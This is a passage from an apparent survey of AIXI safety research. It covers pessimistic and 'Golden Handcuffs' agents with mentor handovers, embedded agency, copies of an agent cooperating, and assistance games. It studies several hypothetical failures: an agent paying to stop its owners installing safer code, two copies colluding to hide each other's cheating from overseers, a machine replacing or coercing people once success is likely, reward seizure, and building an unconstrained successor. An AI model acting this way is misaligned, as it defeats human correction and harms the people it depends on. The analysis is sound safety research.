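Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, but they found a simple case in which it does not. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

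An observer who watches the choices and suspects that the coin is slightly biased would probably never become 99% sure of it if the mentor made every choice. When the agent makes most of the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. But the safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that takes the observer past 99%. So the mentor probably makes it, by tossing heads in the ordinary way when the agent's earlier choices have left the observer one head short of passing 99%.

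The coin example is harmless, but a mentor could also press a familiar switch after the agent has changed what the switch is connected to. Under the theorem, the result would still count as the mentor's doing.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to produce similar caution. The agent averages over all its hypotheses, as AIXI does. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the hypotheses allow rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that changing its behaviour could gain it little and might lose it a great deal. The title refers to pay that is too good for an employee to give up.

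The agent goes through these steps in every cycle:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, on a scale where a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for this cycle.
3. Whatever the value is, there is also a small chance that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for many cycles. This chance shrinks over time, and the turns get longer.
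4. If no mentor takes over, the agent takes the first action of its best plan.

The handovers in step 2 are for safety. The random handovers in step 3 let the agent learn what its mentors know without exploring by itself, since exploring could lead it into a trap. These random handovers have to be long because a good strategy may take a while to produce rewards. A mentor can be a person or a trusted AI policy.

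To see the effect of *L*, suppose honest work earns 0.8 per cycle, and the agent has found a way to fix its reward at 1. If it assigns probability *p* to the hypothesis that doing so leads to a reward of −*L* forever, the plan is worth 1 − (*L* + 1)*p* per cycle.

| *L* | The agent prefers honest work if *p* is above | A mentor takes over if every plan carries a *p* of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Never |
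| 10 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |

The designer could get the same effect by keeping the modelled rewards between 0 and 1 and counting missing predictions as −*L*, which uses the Choquet integral.

### Why a simple new event brings in a mentor

For this to work, the agent must assign enough probability to disaster whenever something new happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it does if the new event is simple to describe. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event *E* in the agent's history. Any hypothesis that fits the history so far can be modified to run this recogniser and set every reward to −*L* once it detects the event. The modified hypothesis is also in the agent's prior, and is only *K*(*E*) bits plus a constant longer than the original. Until the event happens, it fits the history as well as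 the original does.

The agent therefore gives disaster a probability of at least roughly 2 to the power −*K*(*E*), reduced by a constant factor. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

this is enough to push the value down to −1. The constant *C* depends on the universal computer that defines the prior. With an *L* this large, the agent never causes the event until one of its mentors has caused it. If *C* were 10, an event with a 20-bit recogniser would need an *L* of about a billion. With an *L* 100 times larger than the minimum, the mentors would have to cause the event nine times before the agent could.

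The theorem requires only that the recogniser exist, so nobody has to write it. The mentors only have to know something safe to do, whereas a human overseer who blocks dangerous actions would have to recognise every catastrophe. The theorem also improves on the one for the pessimistic agent, because the required *L* does not depend on the true environment's prior probability.

Some forms of wireheading would count as simple events. "The reward has been exactly 1 for 100 cycles in a row" takes few bits to describe, so with a large enough *L*, a mentor would take over the first time it happened. But a mentor would also take over if the agent had earned those rewards by doing its task perfectly. A mentor might even take over at the millionth cycle, just because "cycle one million" has a short description. The agent reacts to novelty and cannot distinguish harmful novelty from other kinds.

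### How well the agent performs, and how often mentors act

Ebtekar and Cohen's other theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At cycle *t*, let *V* be the value the agent can really expect from then on, and let *V*<sub>best</sub> be the value if the best mentor took over for good. In slightly simplified notation, for any small margin *ε*,

$$\frac{\text{expected number of cycles } t \le T \text{ with } V_{\text{best}} - V \ge \varepsilon}{T^{\,2/3 + \varepsilon}} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty$$

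Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order *T*^(2/3 + *ε*). Ignoring *ε* and any constants, that is 10,000 cycles out of the first million (1%) and a million out of the first billion (0.1%). The theorem assumes that the true rewards are never negative and that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Like asymptotic optimality, it measures the agent's performance only from the situation the agent has reached, which may be a trap.

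In the proof, the chance of a random handover in cycle *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and each mentor's turn lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − *γ*)) cycles, where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.99, the agent plans about 100 cycles ahead. At cycle one million, the chance of a handover is 0.01 and a mentor's turn lasts about 230 cycles. The agent acts for an average of 99 cycles between these turns, so the mentors act for 230 of every 329 cycles, or 70% of the time.

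| Cycle | Chance of a handover when no mentor is acting | Length of a turn | Share of cycles in which mentors act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 461 | 4% |

At one cycle per second, a million cycles take about 12 days and a billion take about 32 years. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the mentors' share falls to 0, but people could spend their careers mentoring this agent. AI mentors would be cheaper, though someone would have to show they were safe. A shorter horizon also reduces the mentors' share. If *γ* is 0.9, mentors act only 19% of the time at cycle one million, but the agent plans only about 10 cycles ahead.

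The safety handovers add to this. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most *L* / (1 − *γ*) × ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the starting probability of the true environment. If *L* is 1,000, *γ* is 0.99 and *w* is 2^−100, the limit is about 7 million cycles. Each extra bit in the description of an event means doubling *L*, which doubles this limit.

A larger *L* weakens the guarantee on performance even more. Ebtekar and Cohen give an explicit bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors, and the main term grows with the square of *L*. With the same numbers and a single mentor, the bound is uninformative until about 10^25 cycles have passed. The agent may do much better than its worst-case bound, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to find out whether it can be both safe and useful.

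### Harms that Golden Handcuffs would allow

Many harms, such as injury to people, have no short description. This is also why injury was hard to forbid with a dogmatic prior. Even a 200-bit recogniser would require an *L* of more than 10^60. The agent might still hand over in time if its harmful plan began with some simpler new event, such as its first use of a particular tool. This would not help if mentors had often used the tool, because only the harm would then be new.

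The agent can also repeat harm that its mentors have done. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee therefore depends on the mentors never causing a bad event, even when they take over in the middle of something that the agent or another mentor started. They say researchers need to study how feasible this is. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

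Caution about everything new also rules out some good outcomes. If curing a certain disease is a simple event that takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent will never be the first to cure it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using bolder mentors, if someone can formally verify that they are safe.

No computer can run the agent, because it uses AIXI's prior. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can recognise quickly would make it computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate it.

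### Staying close to what people would do

If the mentors are short programs, then with a large enough *L* the Golden Handcuffs agent never does anything that no mentor would ever do. People are not short programs, so this guarantee would require a different method for human mentors.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, considers an agent that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a trusted person's behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of difference that Hayashi and Takahashi used. If the agent is certain to take an action that the person would take with probability *q*, the penalty is log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is 1 bit if *q* is a half, about 10 bits if *q* is one in a thousand, and infinite if the person would never take the action.

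Nobody can write down a person's exact policy, so the designer must use an imitator that learns from examples. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the person, and in an unfamiliar situation it can't rule much out. It might give a probability of one in a thousand to something the person would never do. The penalty for doing it is then only 10 bits, so the agent will still do it if the reward is large enough.

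The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator instead, which turns the rule into "Don't do anything I might never do". This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any plausible hypothesis about the person. For example:

| Action | One hypothesis about the person | Another hypothesis | Ordinary imitator, with equal weights | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the email | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
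| Wait | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Delete the email | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The penalty for deleting the email is about 3.3 bits with the ordinary imitator and infinite with the pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the chance that it asks a person what to do. If the imitator considers enough hypotheses, the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the person's true policy.

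This covers harms that Golden Handcuffs would miss, because it works no matter how many bits it takes to describe something the person would never do. But it gives the agent less freedom, since the penalty applies to everything the agent does, not just to new events. In an extreme case, the imitator gives every action a probability of 0, and the agent can only ask for help. The agent may also need human oversight indefinitely.

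The penalty also gives little protection against the person's own faults. If the person exaggerates results half the time to please a client, the penalty for exaggerating is only 1 bit, and the agent will exaggerate whenever the extra reward outweighs that.

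## When the agent is part of its environment

The repairs so far change AIXI's objective, its prior or the people who guide it, but nearly all of them treat the agent's thinking as separate from the world it acts in. A real machine would be a physical object that heat, power cuts and people could affect. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such an embedded agent with "dualistic" agents like AIXI, which are larger than their environment and made of different stuff. A dualistic agent can model its environment in every detail and never has to reason about its own parts, whereas an embedded agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes, and the agent's parts can change or work against one another.

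### The boundary in the formula

The programs in AIXI's formula take its actions as inputs and need not model where they come from. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle, whatever happens in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who reacts to the screen but whose brain the game cannot rewrite.

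Suppose AIXI controls a cleaning robot that earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle at normal speed and 0.9 at full speed. Full speed overheats the robot's computer, and after 10 cycles half its commands come out wrong, which cuts the reward to 0.4 per cycle. Over 100 cycles, normal speed earns 80 and full speed earns 9 + 36 = 45. If AIXI's hypotheses leave out the effect of heat on its commands, it expects 90 from full speed and chooses full speed.

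Experience may not correct the mistake. If the robot overheats once and recovers, its history records the wrong commands as if AIXI had chosen them. In that history, low rewards follow bad commands, as a program that ignores heat would predict. One fix is to have AIXI work out, from its past percepts, which action its formula would have chosen in each cycle. It can then compare those choices with the arm movements its camera recorded, and learn that heat changes its commands on their way to the motors. After that, it expects 45 from full speed and slows down.

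### The anvil

The usual example of this problem is a robot that drops an anvil on the computer running its own mind. Orseau's point that AIXI can predict the loss of its sensors still holds, so the difficulty is with the processor. A program that models the robot's world has to insert AIXI's commands somewhere, perhaps at the wire between the processor and the motors, and there the commands keep arriving whatever happens to the processor. The program therefore predicts that the robot can keep operating after it crushes the processor, as long as the wire and the camera survive.

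AIXI would still need a reason to drop the anvil. Suppose it earns 0.8 per cycle, has 1,000 cycles left, and would lose one cycle's reward by dropping the anvil. If it is certain that the processor doesn't matter, it drops the anvil if it sees more than a 0.4% chance that doing so would raise its reward to 1 per cycle from then on. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the anvil would end all reward, it needs about a 20% chance of that gain, so a little doubt about the processor does a lot to protect it.

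In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests creating this doubt with a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors to the agent. Rob answers that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's output perfectly and still be sure that damage to its body would never corrupt its memory. He adds that people learn about their own deaths by watching others die, because they believe they are like other people, but AIXI does not class itself with the machines it observes. It might even expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its body no longer hinders it.

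### Would AIXI learn about its hardware anyway?

Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who discussed it with him. AIXI would see the results of its actions through its camera, just as people can see their own hand when they write, and would build up a model of its hardware. The commenter's summary leaves out "the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is the part under the anvil.

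Engineers could provide evidence about that part too. Suppose they switch the processor off for an hour and then restart it. AIXI sees the clock on the wall jump forward and eliminates every program that predicted an ordinary next picture. The remaining programs have to connect the processor's power supply with the arrival of percepts. Some of them will predict that a crushed processor never comes back on, and such a program need not be much longer than one that makes an exception for anvils. AIXI only has to expect that no more rewards will arrive once the processor is gone, even if it doesn't believe that the processor makes its choices.

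Another commenter imagines an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Whenever one is destroyed, the agent survives and can learn that it no longer sees or acts there. It would still have to generalise from losing some of its machines to losing the last one. Others point out that small children also misjudge mortal danger, and that pain and watchful parents keep most of them alive.

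I think these replies show that a carefully taught AIXI could avoid anvils, but they are less convincing about upgrades. AIXI's formula assumes that its future choices are already the best possible, so it cannot represent a faster processor as improving them.

Neither side has settled the question mathematically. In a post announcing his paper with Hutter, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had looked for, but not found, a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent.

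### AIXItl against a copy of itself

During the 2003 argument about moral training, Yudkowsky told Goertzel that some physically possible problems, which people could easily solve for the maximum reward, were impossible for AIXI to solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. Legg guessed that Yudkowsky had in mind statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system of mathematics. Yudkowsky said he meant something quite different, and that AIXItl would be far better than people at recognising such statements.

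His challenge was a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, the players receive:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, copy 4 |
| Agent defects | Agent 4, copy 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the agent thinks the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Defecting is always worth 1 more, so both players defect and get 1 each. A person who knows that the other player is an exact copy can reason that they will both make the same choice and get either 3 each or 1 each, so the person cooperates.

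AIXItl cannot find this out by simulating its copy. Its programs may use at most *t* steps per cycle, but AIXItl itself needs about *t* × 2^*l*, as *The Problem with AIXI* points out. AIXI cannot simulate its copy either, because its hypotheses are all computable and its copy is not.

If the game is repeated, though, an agent may not need a simulation. "The other player always does what I do" is a very short program. Suppose 100 rounds remain, both players have always defected, and AIXI gives this program a probability of 5% and "the other player always defects" the other 95%. Defecting for the rest of the game is worth 100. Cooperating once is worth 0.05 × 300 + 0.95 × 99, or about 109. AIXI therefore cooperates, and so does its copy, which has the same history and makes the same calculation. Both receive 3. If AIXI then suspects that the other player always cooperates, it can defect again,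 get 1, and rule out that hypothesis too.

The two agents cooperate because each falsely believes that the other is copying it. This belief predicts well only while their histories stay alike. If one agent sees something that the other doesn't, they may choose differently and cooperation can break down. If they play only one round, they have no chance to learn.

A different reply to Yudkowsky was that AIXI is right to defect. On another mailing list in May 2003, Hal Finney wrote that most game theorists would call cooperation irrational even if it yields a higher payoff. Yudkowsky (2003) disagreed in *Status of Superrationality*, appealing to what he called the Golden Law, the principle that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated results, even when they run in different places. He concluded that an agent should choose as though it were deciding the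 output of every copy of its decision process, and said that any sane person who was not a game theorist would take the actions this recommends.

The dispute is about which facts an agent may use when it compares its options. AIXI's formula treats its action as an input from outside the world, so AIXI learns nothing new about the world by choosing it. If the action is part of the world, the choice can be evidence about what a similar machine elsewhere is doing.

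### Letting the environment compute the agent

A theory of embedded agents has to replace both how AIXI learns and how it plans. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares separates inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from learning to achieve goals in that universe.

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) begins by placing the agent's program and memory in the environment and having an outside computer run the program, much as in their work on the delusion box. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will actually be. The agent can therefore predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI and AIXItl cannot predict a change to their own code even in principle.

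The change also rules out an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, some environment reads the agent's program and gives that agent a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

Orseau and Ring then remove the outside computer, so that the environment performs all the agent's computations. The value of a sequence of states becomes

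$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here *π*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, *ρ* gives the probability of each next state, *u* is the utility function, and *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much step *t* counts. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum inside it, because once the agent is running, physics determines what it does. The only choice is the initial program, *π*<sub>1</sub>, which the programmers pick from all programs up to a certain length. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

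In an example set in the Game of Life, the agent is a square of cells containing a small pattern called its heart. It scores 1 for each step in which the heart is intact, and passing gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider will arrive in 30 steps and the agent is judged over 1,000 steps. One program needs 50 steps to work out a perfect way to dodge, while another takes 5 steps to apply a crude rule with an 80% chance of keeping the heart safe throughout. The perfect program scores 30, while the crude one averages 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 30 = 806. AIXI's theory would still rank the perfect program higher because it assumes that computation takes no time.

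This model covers everything an embedded agent might face, but it gives little guidance on building one. Orseau and Ring admit that we lack insight into *ρ*, the universe we live in, and that the boundary between the agent and the world may blur as soon as the agent starts running. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence because it rests on so few assumptions.

### Reflective oracles

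A narrower fix would keep AIXI's formula and let its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Simulation alone won't do this, because two agents predicting each other by simulation would each have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) avoids this regress by having agents read each other's code and search for proofs about it. A program that cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate then cooperates with a copy of itself.

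*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) takes a different approach. The universal prior is uncomputable because some programs never halt. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt, would get around this problem. But it cannot do the same for programs that consult the oracle, and an agent that uses the universal prior is such a program.

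A reflective oracle can answer questions about such programs because it sometimes answers at random. Each question is whether a program that uses the oracle will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite "yes" makes the program output 0 and a definite "no" makes it output 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. That probability equals the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

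With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can include other copies of itself among its hypotheses and predict them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and may have received too little attention. One reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate the resulting agent. But the agent itself still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

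This agent defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma even when its predictions are correct. It may know the exact value of *p* for its copy, but defecting still gives an expected reward of 1 + 3*p*, compared with 3*p* for cooperating. Each agent correctly predicts that the other will defect, and defects too.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change. Their Joint AIXI uses the universal prior to predict a single sequence that contains both its percepts and its own actions. Its hypotheses therefore have to explain what the agent does as well as what it sees. In slightly simplified notation, when the agent considers action *a* after history *h*, the weight of hypothesis *ν* becomes

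$$w(\nu \mid h, a) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h, a)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h, a)}$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action. In AIXI's own formula, hypotheses gain or lose weight only through their predictions of percepts.

Suppose Joint AIXI is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1.

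| | Chance that the other player cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI cooperates | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| AIXI defects | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Joint AIXI cooperates | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Joint AIXI defects | 0.18 | 1.54 |

Joint AIXI cooperates because its cooperation would be evidence for the first hypothesis. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. AIXI instead follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

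Researchers had generally assumed that Joint AIXI would fail to learn, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule quickly. They proved that some infinite sequence of actions would keep Joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably confident of it.

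A second theorem shows that if the designer rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. This suggests that the original version goes wrong because it keeps giving some probability to there being no next percept at all, not because it keeps expecting the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpreted this missing probability as death. The shortfall compounds, so an agent that gave the true reward a probability of 0.9 on each of 50 occasions would have given the whole run a probability of only about 0.5%.

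The harmful sequence of actions cannot come from any computable rule, and Joint AIXI might never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter assumed worst-case actions because AIXI's actions don't come from any hypothesis in its own prior. Whether Joint AIXI behaves well when it picks its own actions remains open, as does the case of environments with randomness. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines this kind of evidential reasoning with reflective oracles, which can allow the agent's hypotheses to cover its own actions.

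### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, develop the same combination into a general theory of agents that learn alongside one another. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, other agents and how they learn. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and uses these predictions to plan.

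The theory needs a "grain of truth", which means the real universe must be among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when every agent models all the others. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this requirement while keeping every computable universe in the prior. The agents can then predict one another consistently, through any number of layers of "I think that you think".

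In classical game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing its own move while the others keep theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect at this equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which each player also considers what its own move reveals about the others. They prove that their agents converge to a version of it in which each agent responds almost as well as possible to its own beliefs about the universe. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate in a single round without reading each other's code.

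The preference for short programs makes such similarities more likely from the start. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing a universe with an unrelated second agent requires a separate description of that agent, while describing one with two copies requires only a short instruction to reuse the first description. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the odds that the other agent is a copy are at least about 1 to 32, even against all the unrelated agents combined.

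Those odds are too low for cooperation. If the other player is a copy with probability *q* and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating is worth 3*q* − 1 more than defecting, so *q* has to be above one third. But suppose the agent first watches the other player solve some unrelated problems, on which a player that isn't a copy would match the agent's choices half the time. Each match doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. After five matches the odds are even, and the agent cooperates.

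According to Meulemans and colleagues, copies of an agent cooperate because each one gets more reward for itself by doing so.

### What embedding changes for people

None of these repairs adds a term for anyone's welfare. Orseau and Ring's utility function could score how well people are doing, but somebody would have to write that function, which brings back the problem of finding people in a model of the world. The other designs still maximise reward, however well they model their own hardware.

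Embedding gives the agent better reasons to protect itself, which affects people's ability to correct it. Suppose a robot earns 0.8 per cycle with 100 cycles left. Its owners plan to install new code that makes it more careful around people but cuts its reward to 0.6 per cycle. AIXI cannot represent the new code as a change in its own future choices, so it expects a total of 80 whether or not the owners go ahead, and it has no reason to stop them. An embedded agent expects only 60 after the change, so it would give up almost 20 units of reward to prevent it. Ring and Orseau's survival agents already had a reason to guard their code. A full understanding of its own hardware would give the same reason to any reward maximiser whose makers might rewrite it in a way that lowers its reward.

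AIXI's blindness is an unreliable safety feature. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* remarks that an AIXI foolish enough to destroy itself is only a waste of money, but AIXI may learn to guard its processor in the ordinary way. The blindness also does nothing to stop AIXI from seizing its reward channel.

Cooperation between similar agents could help people if it keeps machines from fighting one another at human expense, but it could also work against them. Suppose people ask two copies of an agent to check each other's work for cheating, and the rewards follow the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reporting the other copy counts as defecting. In a single round, two AIXI agents would report each other, as people want, but two agents that reason evidentially would both stay silent and collect 3 each. People could avoid this by setting the rewards so that any gain for one copy is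 a loss for the other, as in Cohen and colleagues' room with two agents.

People are unlikely to benefit much from the similarity. A person's decisions come from a very different process, so the agent's choice to cooperate would be poor evidence that the person will do the same. If *q* is 0.05, cooperating with a person in a single round is worth 0.85 less than defecting. The agent would need some other reason to cooperate with people, such as continuing to depend on them.

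## What a symbiotic system of people and machine would require

A machine that continued to need people would have a reason to look after them, even if nobody controlled its reward. Some writers hope that good conduct could come from a lasting partnership like this, which they often call symbiosis, rather than from a signal that people send to a separate maximiser. The term has no standard formal definition in this field. Here, it means that people and a machine depend on each other over the long term and each shapes what the other does. Biologists also count parasites as symbiotic, so a symbiotic system need not benefit both sides.

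### Arguments for symbiosis

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, doubts that a separate superintelligence could exist. He wrote *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that AI systems might design ever more intelligent successors. Heylighen argues that intelligence is embodied, embedded and extended, meaning it depends on a body, on its surroundings, and on tools and other people. It develops through rich and constant exchange with the world, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. If he is right, people would be part of any superintelligence instead of being ruled by a separate one.

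AIXI learns only by acting and observing, so it is not quite a brain in a vat. Chalmers similarly argues in *The Singularity* that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can build them in, for example by giving an AI a robot body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Those systems need not be human, so Heylighen's argument gives a machine a reason to have other intelligent systems around it, but no reason to keep humans in particular.

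*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a published reply to a paper on the Global Brain, grants that a benevolent Global Brain is plausible. But it finds no strong argument that a benevolent one is more likely than disasters in which individual AI systems become superintelligent and dominant first.

AIXI separates the agent from its environment and observations from rewards, while Solomonoff's method of prediction needs neither boundary. One proposed model of universal intelligence keeps Solomonoff's method and drops the reward. It learns from examples of right behaviour, gives more weight to simpler policies that fit them, and picks its actions at random according to those weights. An animal's examples are everything its ancestors did and survived. People would supply the examples for a machine, and people and machines could then evolve together.

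This model has no reward for the agent to seize, but somebody still has to choose the examples. Critics say it relies only on the past and leaves all judgement to a caretaker. Defenders answer that natural or artificial selection does the caretaker's job. Selection explains why an animal behaves in ways that kept its ancestors alive, but that is different from behaving well towards others. The model also keeps the boundary between agent and environment, so it is only partly non-dualistic.

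The political case for symbiosis is that a machine that always tries to do what its operators want would give them enormous power, and over enough years somebody would abuse it. An army that puts its leader's wishes above the law poses a similar danger. This danger lasts as long as the machine exists, even if the technical problem of obedience is solved. Supporters of symbiosis would prefer a machine that no individual can take over and that serves society across generations, somewhat as a constitutional court or a university does.

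The machine in a symbiotic system would need preferences of its own to resist a would-be dictator, but those preferences could also make it resist people who have found a real fault in it.

### How long dependence would hold AIXI

Suppose AIXI earns 0.9 per step by working with people. If it replaces them with machines, it earns 1 per step if this succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let *p* be the probability of success. An attempt is worth

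$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

per step, so AIXI cooperates only while *p* is below 0.9. While AIXI is new and *p* is 0.3, cooperation is worth three times as much as an attempt, and dependence works well. Once AIXI has learned enough to raise *p* to 0.95, it replaces people for a gain of 0.05 per step. Dependence therefore holds a reward maximiser only as long as people are hard to replace.

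The threshold is this high only because AIXI loses so much reward if it fails. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, and after a failed attempt AIXI goes just 10 steps without reward before people agree to work with it again. An attempt is then worth 1,000*p* + 891(1 − *p*), compared with 900 for cooperating throughout. AIXI makes the attempt once *p* exceeds about 8%. To deter it, people would have to be willing to end the partnership for good, which is difficult if they have come to depend on AIXI as well.

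AIXI might also keep people but stop cooperating with them. If cooperation yields a reward of 0.9 per step, forced labour yields 0.95, and a failed attempt to impose it yields 0, AIXI prefers force once its chance of success is above 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. AIXI could therefore need people without giving them much say, as farmers do with cows.

These failures suggest what a symbiotic system would need:

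- People's contribution has to stay valuable as the machine becomes more capable.
- The machine has to learn its aims from people and never treat them as settled. Otherwise people are only a means to its reward.
- It needs a model of itself and its partners, so that it can understand what they are telling it and how its own choices affect them.
- People must still be able to judge what it does and refuse.
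- It must not be able to do better by changing what people want. This danger arises because its aims come from them.

Goertzel hoped that a system raised in human company would come to value people. Such an upbringing might produce a partnership like this, but it does not specify one. Assistance games come closer to specifying one.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a quantity *θ*, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and learns more by watching what the person does.

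This differs from copying a person's goals. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Unlike AIXI, the robot chooses its actions from what it has seen of the world and the person, and it receives no reward signal that it could seize.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.51, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. The robot initially considers every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

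| The person makes | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |

A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one paperclip and one staple, worth 1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign of a clear preference, so the person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that the preference is weak. Nobody has to program the person to teach or the robot to learn, because the shared reward makes both worthwhile.

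The robot has to interpret the person's choice correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance, but note that a real system would also have to cope with misunderstandings. People's choices are harder to interpret outside such a small game. Someone who eats vegetables every day may love them or may only want to stay healthy, and a helpful cook needs to know which.

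Assistance games therefore give the robot a partial model of its partner but no model of itself, because the game's world does not include the robot's mind. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe predict themselves and one another, but each pursues its own reward. A symbiotic system would need one theory that combines this self-prediction with the shared reward of assistance games.

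Solving assistance games used to be practical only when the person had few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles a version in which an assistant helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. It has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work had fewer than 20. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Computational difficulty is therefore a weaker objection than it was, though both results assume a shared reward.

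### The off-switch game

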